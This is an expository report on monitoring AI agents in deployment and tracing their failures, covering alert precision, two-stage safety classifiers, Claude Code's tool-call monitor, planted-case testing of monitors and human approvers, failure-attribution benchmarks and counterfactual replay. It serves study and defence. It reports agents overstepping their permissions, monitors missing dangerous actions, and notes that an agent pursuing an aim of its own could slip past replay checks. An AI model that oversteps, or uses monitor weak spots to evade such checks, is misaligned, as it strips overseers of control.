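| Assumed case | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check, false alarms independent | 9 | 582 | 1.5% | 90% |
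| One check, false alarms in blocks of five steps | 9 | 119 | 7% | 90% |
| One check, false alarms at every step of a run or none | 9 | 10 | 47% | 90% |
| Two checks, false alarms independent | 8 | 29 | 22% | 81% |

Although correlation within a run thus improves precision, correlation between the two checks reduces it. If the unusual style causes errors in both checks, the second might clear only half of the false alerts, and precision would be 2.7% rather than 22%. An organisation should therefore measure the second check's performance on alerts that the first one raised.

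A monitor's errors can also be correlated across runs. If all ten bad runs in a day come from the same fault, the monitor may flag all of them or none, so a monitor with an average recall of 90% would still catch nothing on some days. Likewise, a change in the format of the order list could set off thousands of false alerts in one afternoon.

Published false alarm rates are often much too high for a deployment of this size. *AgentForesight* (2026) tested models that audit runs in progress. A model trained for this task raised false alarms on 2.4% of safe runs, which would mean about 237 a day in the assumed deployment. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest commercial model without that training, raised them on 43%, and Gemma3-4B, a small open model, on 98%. The paper treats rates of up to 20% as deployable, but a 20% rate would produce about 2,000 false alarms a day here.

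Setting the threshold to meet a false alarm target can silence a monitor. *PrefixGuard* (2026) chose thresholds intended to keep false alarms to 10% of successful runs, but in 25 of 48 experiments the monitor raised no alert on any test run. It sorted runs into only a few levels of risk, and so many successful runs had reached the highest level that alerting on that level alone would have exceeded the limit. The false alarm rate alone would not reveal this failure, because a monitor that never alerts has no false alarms. The method worked well on τ²-bench, with a recall of 84% at a false alarm rate of 9%.

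There is a good argument for choosing precision over recall when people have to act on the alerts. OpenAI accepted a modest loss of recall in its automatic code reviewer because users bypass a check that is slow or noisy. Srikumar and Nguyen write that computer security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of those working in security operations centres report burnout. But the right balance depends on the harm. By the arithmetic for the $2 check, many false alerts are worth accepting if a missed case costs enough.

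### Two-stage monitoring and its cost

The second check in the assumed deployment examines about 6% of runs, so it can be slow and expensive without adding much to the total cost. The average cost per run is the cost of the cheap first check plus the cost of the second check multiplied by the share of runs that reach it.

Anthropic has published detailed figures for classifiers that screen chats for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. These classifiers monitor conversations rather than tool calls, but the compute adds up the same way. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version examined all traffic and increased compute by 23%. In a later version, a small model screened every exchange and passed about 10% to a model that used roughly three times as much compute. If the larger model uses one unit of compute per exchange,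 the average is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1, or 0.43 units. The small model accounts for 77% of that, so any further reduction had to come mainly from the first stage.

Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the small model with a probe, a simple classifier that reuses the chat model's internal computations and adds almost no computation of its own. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic to the larger model. The complete system has 3.5% of the earlier design's 23% overhead, which works out to 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* gives the overhead as about 1%. Part of the saving came from an updated version of the larger model, which had already cut that model's computation by two thirds, and not from using two stages. A shop that rents its model from another company usually can't use a probe, and would need fixed rules or a small model for its first stage.

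Claude Code's monitor of tool calls also has two stages. In the first, a model answers only yes or no to whether a call should be blocked, and favors blocking in uncertain cases. If the answer is yes, the same model checks the call again, this time reasoning before it decides. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and misses on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped.

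| Claude Code's monitor | False alarms per action | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second look cleared 95% of the false alarms and kept 89% of the true ones, very close to the figures assumed in the arithmetic above. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Cases the quick stage doesn't flag never get a second look, so it makes sense to set that stage to flag too much.

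If false alarms are independent, a rate of 0.4% per action means that 21% of sound runs with 60 checked actions would contain at least one. Anthropic can tolerate this because a false alarm causes little disruption. Claude Code receives the refusal with a reason and usually finds another way, and the software calls in a person only after three refusals in a row or twenty in total.

Two stages work best when they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other, and that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks. Dubey compared the statistical monitor with a language model on the same set of runs. The language model caught every run in which the agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of the runs with corrupted content. The statistical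 monitor caught all the runs with corrupted content.

Dubey's preprint also shows the risk of relying on assumed figures. When planning how to combine the two, Dubey assumed that the language model would catch 90% of failures, but the measured rate was 55%.

### When an alert comes too late

Even an accurate alert can't prevent an irreversible action if it arrives afterward. The refund agent paid the money at the third of its five steps. A monitor that checks each call before it runs could have stopped the payment, but one that scores completed steps could not. Recall figures often don't account for when alerts arrive. If a monitor flags 90% of bad runs but half of those alerts come after the payment, the shop has a chance to prevent the loss in only 45% of bad runs.

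Monitors that accumulate evidence over several steps have particular difficulty when a run ends soon after it goes wrong. Dubey applied the statistical monitor to 771 failed runs that other researchers had collected. In 61% of them, the run ended within three steps of first going wrong, and the monitor caught none of these failures. It caught 51% of the failures where at least nine steps remained, but only 7% of all the failures left that much time. This kind of monitor is better suited to an agent that works on a program for hours than to one that handles a refund in five steps.

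A fixed check can be faster because it needs only one piece of evidence. Dubey also tested whether each tool result had a form that the tool could return. The check caught fewer than half of the cases with corrupted content, but nearly all of its alerts (215 of 218) came within one step of the corruption. It raised no false alarms on 1,825 sound runs.

How early an alert must come depends on what the agent is about to do. Claude Code may edit files inside a project without the monitor's approval, because developers can review the changes and restore the old version. The monitor must approve a payment or an e-mail before the agent sends it. An alert must also reach someone who can act on it, and the early signs of trouble before the Hugging Face attack did not reach anyone who could.

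A late alert still has some value. The shop can ask the customer to return the money, and it can search other runs for the same mistake before more customers receive the wrong refund.

### Measuring recall with planted cases

Precision is fairly easy to measure, because someone can review the alerts and count how many were real. Recall is harder to measure, because nobody knows how many bad runs the monitor missed. In the assumed deployment, the first check leaves about 9,400 runs unflagged each day, and one of them is bad. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have about a one in ten chance of finding it.

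The alternative is to plant cases with known errors. The shop could copy 100 sound traces, change the order number in each refund call to that of another order by the same customer, adjust the later steps to match, and feed the copies to the monitor. If it flags 90, the estimated recall is 90%, with a margin of error from about 83% to 94%. The shop should keep some cases away from whoever tunes the monitor, because otherwise the monitor may be fitted to the test cases and do worse on other errors.

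Anthropic did this with Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety problems. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into real coding runs and gave Anthropic some of them to improve its monitor. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the improved monitor caught about half of those the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

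Planted cases can test people too. In another Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent and approved or refused its commands. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic has an interest in the result, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. Still, a human approver who sees hundreds of harmless requests is a much weaker check than most organisations would assume.

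The main weakness of planted cases is that they may not resemble the errors an agent really makes. Claude Code's monitor missed 5.7% of artificial attempts to leak data but 17% of real cases of overstepping, though these are also different kinds of problem. Dubey found that the statistical monitor, which had done well on many planted failures, caught only one of three cases in which an agent had invented something on its own. Without recalibration, it ranked naturally occurring failures no better than chance.

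Real cases are a better test, but they are scarce and not a random sample. Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Cases that nobody noticed are missing from the set, so the monitor's true miss rate may be higher than 17%.

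## Finding the cause from the record

When the shop discovers that its agent refunded $400 for a $40 kettle, someone still has to work out why. The first part of this work is identifying the agent and the step responsible for the failed run, which researchers call failure attribution. Many methods also classify the failure, for example as a misread instruction or an invented fact.

### Tracing the wrong refund back

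An engineer starts by collecting the complete trace and writing down the expected outcome, in this case a $40 refund on order 7731 and a confirmation e-mail. She needs the expected outcome because every step in the trace looks correct for the order the agent chose.

She then works backwards from the payment, asking at each step whether the agent introduced the mistake or received it. The e-mail and the closing note only report a refund that had already gone out. The refund call at step 3 contains the wrong order number, although the list from step 1 gives both numbers correctly and the complaint mentions a kettle. The agent therefore introduced the mistake at step 3, and she can record "refund agent, step 3, selected the wrong order". If a mail-sorting agent had cut the word "kettle" from the complaint, the same search would have led her to that agent's run.

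Step 3 is the decisive step, the earliest one where a correction would have made the run succeed. The symptom appeared later, as a $400 gap in the shop's account. The underlying cause existed before the run began. The order list shows no product names, and the numbers 7713 and 7731 are easy to confuse. An engineer who ends the diagnosis at step 3 might tell the agent to check order numbers more carefully, which would leave the list as confusing as before.

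Sometimes the fault lies entirely outside the agent. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Hu, Shukla and Huang) notes that a coding agent may fail a benchmark task because the specification is ambiguous, the test is unreliable or the test environment is broken. A method that must always blame one of the agent's steps would misdiagnose these failures. The trace also may not contain the cause. It shows that the refund agent never mentioned order 7731, but explaining why the model omitted it might require examining the model's internal computations.

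### Two definitions of the responsible step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive step by an imagined correction. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake at step t is decisive if

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0,

where the later steps adjust to the correction. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

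Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead look for the point of no return:

t* = the smallest t such that every possible continuation after step t fails.

Under both definitions, the refund agent's failure step is step 3 if the payment is final. But if the payment processor lets the agent cancel a refund within an hour, the run can still succeed after step 3, because the agent could cancel the $400 refund and pay $40. The failure step under the second definition is then step 5, when the agent ends the run without checking what it paid, while under the first definition it is still step 3.

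Chen and colleagues intend this difference. If one agent invents a fact and another agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through, they hold the checker responsible. This helps an organisation find weak checks, but identifying the earlier step, where the fact was invented, is more useful for reducing the number of mistakes. In practice, nobody can try every continuation of a run, so people have to judge when it became hopeless.

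### How well a language model finds the step

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several agents share a task. The tasks are questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning over the results. A program put together the teams behind 126 of the runs, which have at most ten steps each. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of agents from Microsoft, and can exceed 100 steps. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours identifying the agent and step responsible for each failure, or about 27 minutes per run.

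The researchers then had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, do the same work in three ways. In the first, the model read the whole log at once and named an agent and a step. In the second, it read the log one step at a time and stopped at the first step it labeled a mistake. In the third, a halving search, it picked which half of the log contained the mistake, then did the same with that half until one step remained.

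Reading the whole log worked best for identifying the agent responsible for a failure, with an average accuracy of 53.5%, while reading step by step worked best for finding the step where the mistake happened, at 14.2%. No single method achieved both figures, although the paper's abstract attributes them to "the best method". The whole-log method found only 8.7% of the steps, less than the 11.6% expected from random guessing, and the step-by-step method identified the right agent only 32% of the time. A model that sees the whole conversation can judge which agent caused the failure, but it seems to have trouble locating one step in a long log.

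Long runs are especially hard. In Magentic-One logs of 93 steps or more, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps. The results are more useful if an engineer only needs to know roughly where the decisive step is. When Zhang and colleagues accepted any answer within five steps of the labelled one, the whole-log method's accuracy on Magentic-One rose from about 4% to 43%.

The errors also partly cancel out over many runs. All three methods correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one that most often made the decisive mistake. A developer could therefore use attribution to decide which agent to improve first, even if she wouldn't trust it to explain a single failure.

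### What complete traces add

Who&When records what each agent wrote but leaves out much of what it read, such as its instructions and the exact history it was given. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the dataset's runs, a developer could not reliably find the cause from such a log. The refund agent's trace would have the same gap if it lacked the order list.

TraceElephant is a new benchmark built from 220 failed runs of three systems, including Magentic-One and a coding agent. Its traces include the inputs, the tool results and a description of how each system works. The best method that used only the stored trace was an agent that searched the trace and retrieved the parts it needed. It named the right component, usually an agent, in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%.

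Without the inputs and the system description, the same method found only 17% of the steps. Chen and colleagues call the difference a 76% improvement, a relative gain that amounts to 13 percentage points. The inputs mattered most, because removing them alone reduced the rate to 19%. Having the correct answer to the task also helped, and without it the method found 26.1% of the steps.

The position of the mistake made an even larger difference in Magentic-One's runs. The method found the failure step 52% of the time when it fell in the last third of a run, compared with 8% in the first third. Late mistakes tend to leave a visible contradiction nearby. An early mistake, such as dividing the task badly, may cause no trouble until much later, and by then the trace contains many other suspicious steps.

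### Following an error through the run

Several newer methods try to separate the original mistake from later steps that repeat it. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents one called EMFA. It first finds the step where the failure became visible, then maps which steps used information from which others. It works backwards through this map and keeps only the steps that fed into the failure. A language model then reads those steps in order and labels where an error entered, spread, changed or was corrected.

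In the refund run, the closing note depends on the payment, which depends on the order number chosen at step 3. EMFA should label step 3 as the source and the e-mail and closing note as carriers. EMFA searches separately for loops, because agents that keep repeating a useless search may fail without passing on any false information. Finally, a model predicts, without rerunning the task, whether correcting each of up to four suspect steps would have prevented the failure.

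The table compares EMFA with CHIEF, an earlier method that ranks possible errors using a graph of causes, and with the three original methods. All figures are for Who&When, and no method had access to the correct answers. The figures for the original methods come from Zhang and colleagues, and those for CHIEF and EMFA come from Liao and colleagues.

| Method | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams |
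|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12% | 4% | 29% | 19% |
| Whole log at once | 53% | 4% | 51% | 14% |
| Step by step | 33% | 9% | 26% | 15% |
| Halving the log | 36% | 7% | 30% | 17% |
| CHIEF | 72% | 29% | 69% | 46% |
| EMFA | 74% | 33% | 67% | 50% |

Methods have improved substantially since 2025. On the generated teams, all three original methods were worse than random guessing at finding the step, while EMFA finds it half the time. EMFA's lead over CHIEF is much less certain, since on Magentic-One it amounts to two runs out of 58.

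Some of EMFA's accuracy may also come from matching the annotators' habits. It includes rules on, for example, whether to blame the author of a plan or the agent that carried it out, which annotators also have to settle by convention. When Liao and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with three other models, step accuracy on the generated teams fell to about 40%.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Anomalies to Failures* that identifying a single step is not enough to explain a failure, and they draw a causal error graph instead. The graph distinguishes between anomalies, which look odd but do no harm, errors, which helped cause the failure, and the failure itself. For the refund agent, a repeated policy look-up would be an anomaly. The wrong order number would be an error that caused a second error (the misleading e-mail) and contributed to the failure (a $400 loss). An engineer reading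 the graph can see that correcting the e-mail would not have prevented the loss.

Current models are poor at drawing these graphs. Yang and colleagues tested their system on 100 failed runs, using a strict score that requires exact matches with a reference graph. With Claude Opus 4.7, the system scored 20.5 out of 100, barely above the 19.3 that the same model scored in an ordinary coding agent given the run already divided into events. The system scored only 2 on the links from one error to the next. The reference graphs came mainly from AI systems, one of which used the same Claude model, so they may miss the same errors it does. Eight human experts labelled the same runs, and the AI-made graphs scored 71.5 out of 100 against theirs on a more lenient scale.

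Microsoft's AgentRx relies more on explicit rules. It turns tool descriptions and company policies into checks that a program can run, applies them at each step and records evidence of any violation. It then looks for the first step from which the agent could not recover. According to *Systematic debugging for AI agents*, AgentRx improved failure localization by 23.6% over prompting a model directly, on 115 hand-labelled runs.

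An engineer can verify a recorded violation more easily than a model's opinion, but a fixed check catches only the mistakes it covers. To catch the coffee machine refund, AgentRx would need a rule that the refunded product must match the one in the complaint, though the order list did not include product names.

Another approach is to train a model on labelled failures. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, trained one that combines each step with the steps around it and with the behaviour of the agent that took it. The model found 63.3% of the faulty steps in a dataset called TracerTraj, compared with 20.5% for the method that reads the whole log at once. That comparison is fair within the dataset, but the 63.3% is little guide to how the model would rank against EMFA on Who&When.

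### When a high score reflects the labels

All these accuracy figures measure agreement with a label, and people do not always agree on the label. In Who&When, the annotators were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their own answers. In TraceElephant, first-round agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In both cases, the experts then discussed the difficult runs until they agreed on one label for each, though other answers may still have been reasonable.

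A failure can also be fixed equally well at any of several steps. In the refund run, the agent could have chosen order 7731 at step 3, or asked the customer which order had arrived damaged before it looked up the policy at step 2. Either change would have prevented the wrong payment, yet a method that named step 2 would score zero. Judging a diagnosis by whether acting on it changes the result avoids this problem, but it requires rerunning the task.

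A more basic objection is that a rule can sometimes guess the label without reading the run. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step was correct for 67% to 96% of the failed τ-bench runs they had collected. These figures do not describe benchmarks such as Who&When.

The reason is mostly a labelling convention. In 530 of the 596 failures, no change to the database had made the goal impossible. Typically, the agent had stopped too early or handed the customer to a person, and the label marks where it gave up, which is nearly always close to the end. In the other 66, Naagarajan and Streif confirmed by replay that a specific change had made success impossible. On those failures, the last-step rule did little better than chance. The wrong refund would belong to this group, which made up about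 2% of the retail failures but nearly 40% of the airline ones.

The rule would also do badly on much of TraceElephant, where the failure steps of Magentic-One and the coding agent are concentrated near the start. The result is therefore not a reason to dismiss failure attribution. It is a good reason to subtract what a blind rule achieves, as Naagarajan and Streif propose:

L = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best position rule.

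If a method scores 80% on a benchmark where always naming the last step scores 75%, it gains only 5 points over that rule. A score of 33% is more impressive if the best rule based on position alone gets 10%, because the gain is 23 points. When the position rule's score is subtracted, the tested methods show no gain on runs where the agent gave up, but several published systems keep a clear advantage on other data.

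Benchmark makers can avoid arguments over labels by planting the error themselves. For each of the 12,326 failed runs in *Who&When Pro*, its makers replayed a successful run up to a chosen step and introduced an error there, so they know which step is responsible. But planting an error can leave marks unrelated to the mistake. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 of these runs, from an agent that plays text-based games. In 310 of them, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error. Picking the last step with any reasoning was therefore correct 99.7% of the time, while GPT-4.1, which read the runs, was correct 58.8% of the time.

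Models trained on these labels learned the shortcut. Two small models that Xu and Gao trained scored at least 99.7%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning to the later steps. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not trained on these labels, lost at most 9 points.

A related problem appeared in AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes planted errors with mistakes that agents made on their own. A simple classifier that used only the words of the current step scored 50.3% overall, the same as GPT-4.1. The classifier found 66% of the planted errors but only 20% of the natural ones, whereas GPT-4.1 found 48% and 55%. A team choosing a diagnosis tool should ask how accurate it is on natural failures, since those are the ones the team will need to explain. Xu and Gao did not examine TracerTraj, but the high score of the model trained by Jiang and colleagues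 should be checked in the same way.

### Why developers still read traces themselves

If a tool names the right step in about a third of long runs, an engineer who relies on it will usually start in the wrong place. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives this limited accuracy as the reason developers remain indispensable for finding root causes. The work is slow, taking several minutes to tens of minutes per failed run according to Jiang and colleagues.

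The logs are part of the difficulty. For *XAGEN*, Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people who work with multi-agent systems. One sometimes waited ten minutes for a run to finish to check a fix. Another complained that agents carry on to the end after something has clearly gone wrong. The researchers built a tool that turns the log into a flowchart of agents, tasks and tools, and adds a language model's judgment of each result. Eight test users rated it above raw logs combined with a commercial monitoring dashboard, and liked the flowchart best. The study measured their opinions, not how quickly or accurately they found errors.

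InconLens instead helps developers compare several runs of the same task. The software proposes a list of milestones, such as "found the current share price", and the developer corrects it. A diagram then shows how many runs passed each milestone, how many failed there, and how many failed at first but recovered. The developer can select a link in the diagram to see the actions behind it, then open the original log. Comparing runs by milestones helps because two agents may get the same information in quite different ways.

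One developer used InconLens to examine five attempts by Magentic-One to rebalance an investment portfolio. None had fully succeeded. Some runs could not find the files they needed. Others kept searching websites for market prices without making progress, though their logs showed no errors. In some of the partly successful runs, the coordinating agent had instead asked for a short program to fetch the prices. Comparing the runs suggested a specific change in strategy that would have been hard to see in any single log. The evidence is thin, because the developer had helped shape the tool's design.

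The same comparison could help the refund shop. Suppose it runs the kettle complaint ten times on a copy of its systems. In nine runs, the agent opens the details of both orders before it pays, but in the tenth it goes straight from the list to the refund. The tenth trace alone doesn't show that a look-up is missing, but an engineer can see the difference by comparing all ten runs.

Developers can also rely too much on a tool's explanation. In the flowchart study, some participants copied the language model's reasons directly into the agent's instructions. When those reasons are wrong about the cause, this adds a new instruction without fixing the original fault.

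## Testing a diagnosis by running the task again

An engineer who blames step 3 for the wrong refund is in effect predicting that a different action there would have led to the right one. She can test this by restoring the shop's systems to how they were before step 3, changing the action and letting the agent continue. Researchers call this counterfactual replay, and it avoids many of the disputes about labels.

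### Replaying the wrong refund

The engineer works on a copy of the shop's systems, with stand-ins for the payment processor and the mail server so that no customer receives anything. She restores the copy to its state before step 3. Order 7713 has no refund, the account still holds the $400, and the text the agent reads ends with the refund policy. She runs a $40 refund on order 7731 in place of the $400 refund and adds the result to the text the agent reads. The same agent, with the same model and settings, then continues by itself. When it finishes, a program compares the final records with the expected outcome.

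One continuation proves little, because the agent may act differently each time. She therefore restores the state and repeats the test, say five times. Then she runs five more continuations with the agent's original action, the $400 refund. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, a preprint that uses this procedure to score models on their diagnoses, call the difference between the two success rates causal repair:

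causal repair = (1/k) Σ Y_j(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Y_j(t, a)

Here t is the chosen step, a is the original action, a′ is the replacement and k is the number of continuations of each kind. Y_j is 1 if continuation j succeeds and 0 if it fails. If all five continuations succeed after the $40 refund and none after the $400 refund, causal repair is 100 percentage points.

Subtracting the success rate of the original step matters most at steps before the mistake. Suppose the agent picks the wrong order one time in ten, and the engineer wrongly blames the policy look-up at step 2. She replaces it with a search for "broken goods", which returns the same rule. The agent then chooses an order number again and gets it right 90% of the time, so the useless change appears to work. Replaying the original look-up also succeeds 90% of the time, so the causal repair is zero. Even a good change at step 2, such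 as opening the details of both orders, could add at most 10 percentage points, and five continuations of each kind would rarely reveal a difference that small.

Canale and Soulis measured this kind of unaided recovery. In each of 62 failed runs, they picked a step at random, replayed the agent's own action and let the agent continue. Without any correction, 27.7% of these continuations succeeded. In three of the runs, all five continuations succeeded. The researchers had already screened out failures that the agent easily recovered from, so the rate for ordinary failures could well be higher.

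### How well models repair 62 failures

The failures come from OpsWorld, a simulated back office for an online retailer. The agent has 15 tools for reading records, issuing refunds, cancelling orders, sending e-mails and adjusting stock. The tasks contain traps, such as an outdated policy next to the current one, two customers with the same name, or a memo that changes delivery dates because of a strike but has a dull title. The hardest tasks also put facts, such as a handwritten delivery date, in images.

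OpsWorld is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always gives the same result. The software restores a state by repeating every recorded action from the beginning and checks that each result matches the original exactly. Another program, rather than a language model, grades the final records and requires refunds to be correct to the cent.

To collect failures, Canale and Soulis gave the tasks to small models. They kept a failure only if the agent failed the task in at least two of three attempts, counting the first. They also replayed the agent's own first irreversible action five times and discarded the run if more than one continuation succeeded. The 62 remaining runs average 66 steps.

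Thirteen models then diagnosed each failure. They were given the whole trace and told that the run had failed, but not why, and each named one step and one replacement action. The software discarded or shortened any free text in the action so that a model could not use it to give the agent a set of instructions. The model could help only by changing the retailer's records, sending a message or making the agent read something it had missed.

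Grok 4.7, from xAI, had the highest causal repair, at +51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63). Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest Anthropic model in the test, had the lowest, at +32.3. The ranking of the models between them is unreliable. Among the 78 pairs that thirteen models make, about four would differ significantly by chance at the usual 5% threshold, and none did after correction for the number of comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, and Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 15.2 points when the researchers raised it. A team could reasonably conclude that current models repair between a third and a half of such failures with one action, but could not pick the best model from this table.

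Unaided recovery was less common at the steps the models chose than at random steps, and the subtraction lowered the models' scores by only 2 to 12 points. It still changed their ranking. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the fourth-highest success rate before the subtraction (53.2%) but ranked ninth in causal repair.

For five failures, no continuation succeeded, whichever model made the change. Some runs probably contained several independent mistakes, which one action cannot correct. The average causal repair across models was only +13.4 in the 13 runs whose final records showed at least three kinds of error, compared with +73.5 in the 12 runs that lacked only a refund and a proper e-mail.

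A model that agrees with others about where a run went wrong is not necessarily good at repairing it. GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most of the other models in 87% of failures, more often than any other model, but came eighth in causal repair. Always choosing the last step, which works on some labelled benchmarks, also fails here. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to change the final step of every run, it scored 17.1 points lower than when it chose the step itself.

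A model's diagnosis of the same failure can also change between attempts. GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all 62 failures twice and chose the same step 74% of the time. Its overall scores were close, at +37.1 and +33.5, but its scores on individual failures differed by 21 points on average. A team investigating one incident should therefore ask for several diagnoses and test each one with a replay.

### A refund case with several answers

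The models disagreed most about a run in which a customer was owed compensation for late deliveries. The agent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, issued the refunds, e-mailed the customer at step 43 and closed the task at step 44. The grading program found only one fault, a missing or incomplete e-mail.

| Model | Changed action | Successes after the change | Successes with the original action | Causal repair |
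|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 and six others | Step 43, a different e-mail | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-6 Luna | Step 43, a different e-mail | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Step 34, look up one order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Step 34, look up another order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Step 42, refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

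Correcting the e-mail worked best, and looking up an order earlier in the run also helped. Three models chose step 34, but the result depended on which order each one made the agent open. Scoring the models on whether they named the right step would not have shown that difference.

Gemini 3.8 Flash's correction made the outcome worse. Since the e-mail was the only fault in the original run, the refund of €2.66 at step 42 must have been correct. Changing it to €12.26 overpaid the customer, and the agent could not take the money back. When the agent repeated its own refund instead, it then wrote a new e-mail, and three of the five runs succeeded. Applying a plausible diagnosis without testing it can therefore do harm.

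Five continuations give only a rough estimate for one case. If a change had no effect, a gap as wide as 5 against 1 would still occur about 5% of the time, and one as wide as 3 against 0 about 17% of the time. The 17% figure understates the evidence against the refund change, because the wrong payment explains why every continuation failed.

### Explaining a failure and preventing one

A diagnosis made after the run comes too late to stop the payment, so Canale and Soulis also tested whether models could intervene while a run was in progress. Five supervising models each followed 87 recorded runs step by step, including the same 62 failures as before and 25 successful runs. Before every irreversible action, the supervisor saw the run so far and the pending action, which it could allow or replace. It could intervene only once per run and did not know how the run would end.

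The five supervisors were better at recognising failing runs than at rescuing them. They intervened in 306 of 310 cases where the run was failing (62 runs for each supervisor) and in 17 of 125 where it was sound. But their interventions raised the success rate on failing runs by only 31 to 46 percentage points, and many did not save the run.

The successful runs came mostly from a stronger agent than the failing ones, so a supervisor might have told them apart by the agent's style rather than by spotting mistakes. Canale and Soulis checked this with more successful runs by the weaker agents. A supervisor relying on style would have raised more false alarms on these runs than on the stronger agent's successes, but the false alarm rate was lower (8% compared with 18%).

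Even so, 17 false alarms in 125 runs is a rate of about 14%. In the deployment assumed earlier, with 10,000 runs a day of which ten are bad, a supervisor with that rate would interrupt about 1,360 good runs a day. The interruptions did no measurable harm in OpsWorld, where the supervisor usually sent a refund or an e-mail in place of the agent's and the agent still finished the task. They would cost a shop much more if it passed each one to a clerk.

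With 5 points deducted for each intervention, Gemini 3.8 Flash had the largest net gain, 29.1 points over all 87 runs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download, gained 27.5, and GPT-6.1 Sol gained the least, 18.1. Four of the five supervisors had also diagnosed the failures afterwards, which allows a comparison on the same 62 runs, without the deduction.

| Model | Causal repair after the run | Causal repair live | Difference | p-value | False alarms on 25 sound runs |
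|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | −14.5 | 0.002 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | −4.2 | 0.45 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | −1.6 | 0.77 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | +3.2 | 0.61 | 1 |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol had a significant gap, but this shows that a good score on finished runs does not guarantee good live supervision. An organisation should therefore test a supervisor on live decisions before relying on it. The comparison does not show that explaining and preventing are unrelated skills, because the live supervisors could not see the rest of the run and were not told it would fail, so a drop in their scores would have been unsurprising. The other three models may also have gaps that the test was too small to detect. For GPT-6 Luna, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 6.

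GPT-6.1 Sol may have done worse because of how and when it intervened. In 81% of its interventions on failing runs, it made the agent read a document or an order, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. It also tended to intervene early. An agent that has read the right policy can still issue the wrong refund ten steps later, and by then GPT-6.1 Sol had used its only intervention. With two interventions per run, the same habit might have hurt its results much less.

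The restriction to irreversible actions is a less likely explanation, because in 90% of its valid diagnoses after the run, GPT-6.1 Sol had named a step where it could also have intervened live, and its causal repair on those diagnoses was +48.2. Low effort may have contributed, since GPT-6.1 Sol produced about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) at each decision, while the two leading supervisors produced roughly 5,900 and 8,700.

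### An effective repair and the root cause

Causal repair measures whether a change works, but a change can work without being made where the failure began. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that doesn't read the policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy at step 5 or correcting the amount at step 40 can score well.

In the shop example, the replay at step 3 would confirm that choosing order 7731 would have made the run succeed, but it would not show that the order list lacks product names. The engineer could test whether the missing names matter by restoring the state before step 1, adding product names to the list and letting the agent continue. If the agent then chooses the right order more often than it does with the old list, she has evidence for a repair that will also help the next customer.

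The results come from one simulated retailer, and 41 of the 62 failures came from a single small model. Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, but in 210 attempts at 70 tasks, it failed only three tasks repeatedly. It recovered too often when those three were replayed for them to be useful in the test. Nobody yet knows whether the rarer failures of strong agents are as easy to repair. Replay is also harder to use on rare failures, because the original action often succeeds when replayed, so a correction can't improve the result much.

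All the failures were honest mistakes. If an agent knowingly pursued an aim of its own, correcting one action might only delay it, so a replay that ended well would be poor evidence that the agent was safe.

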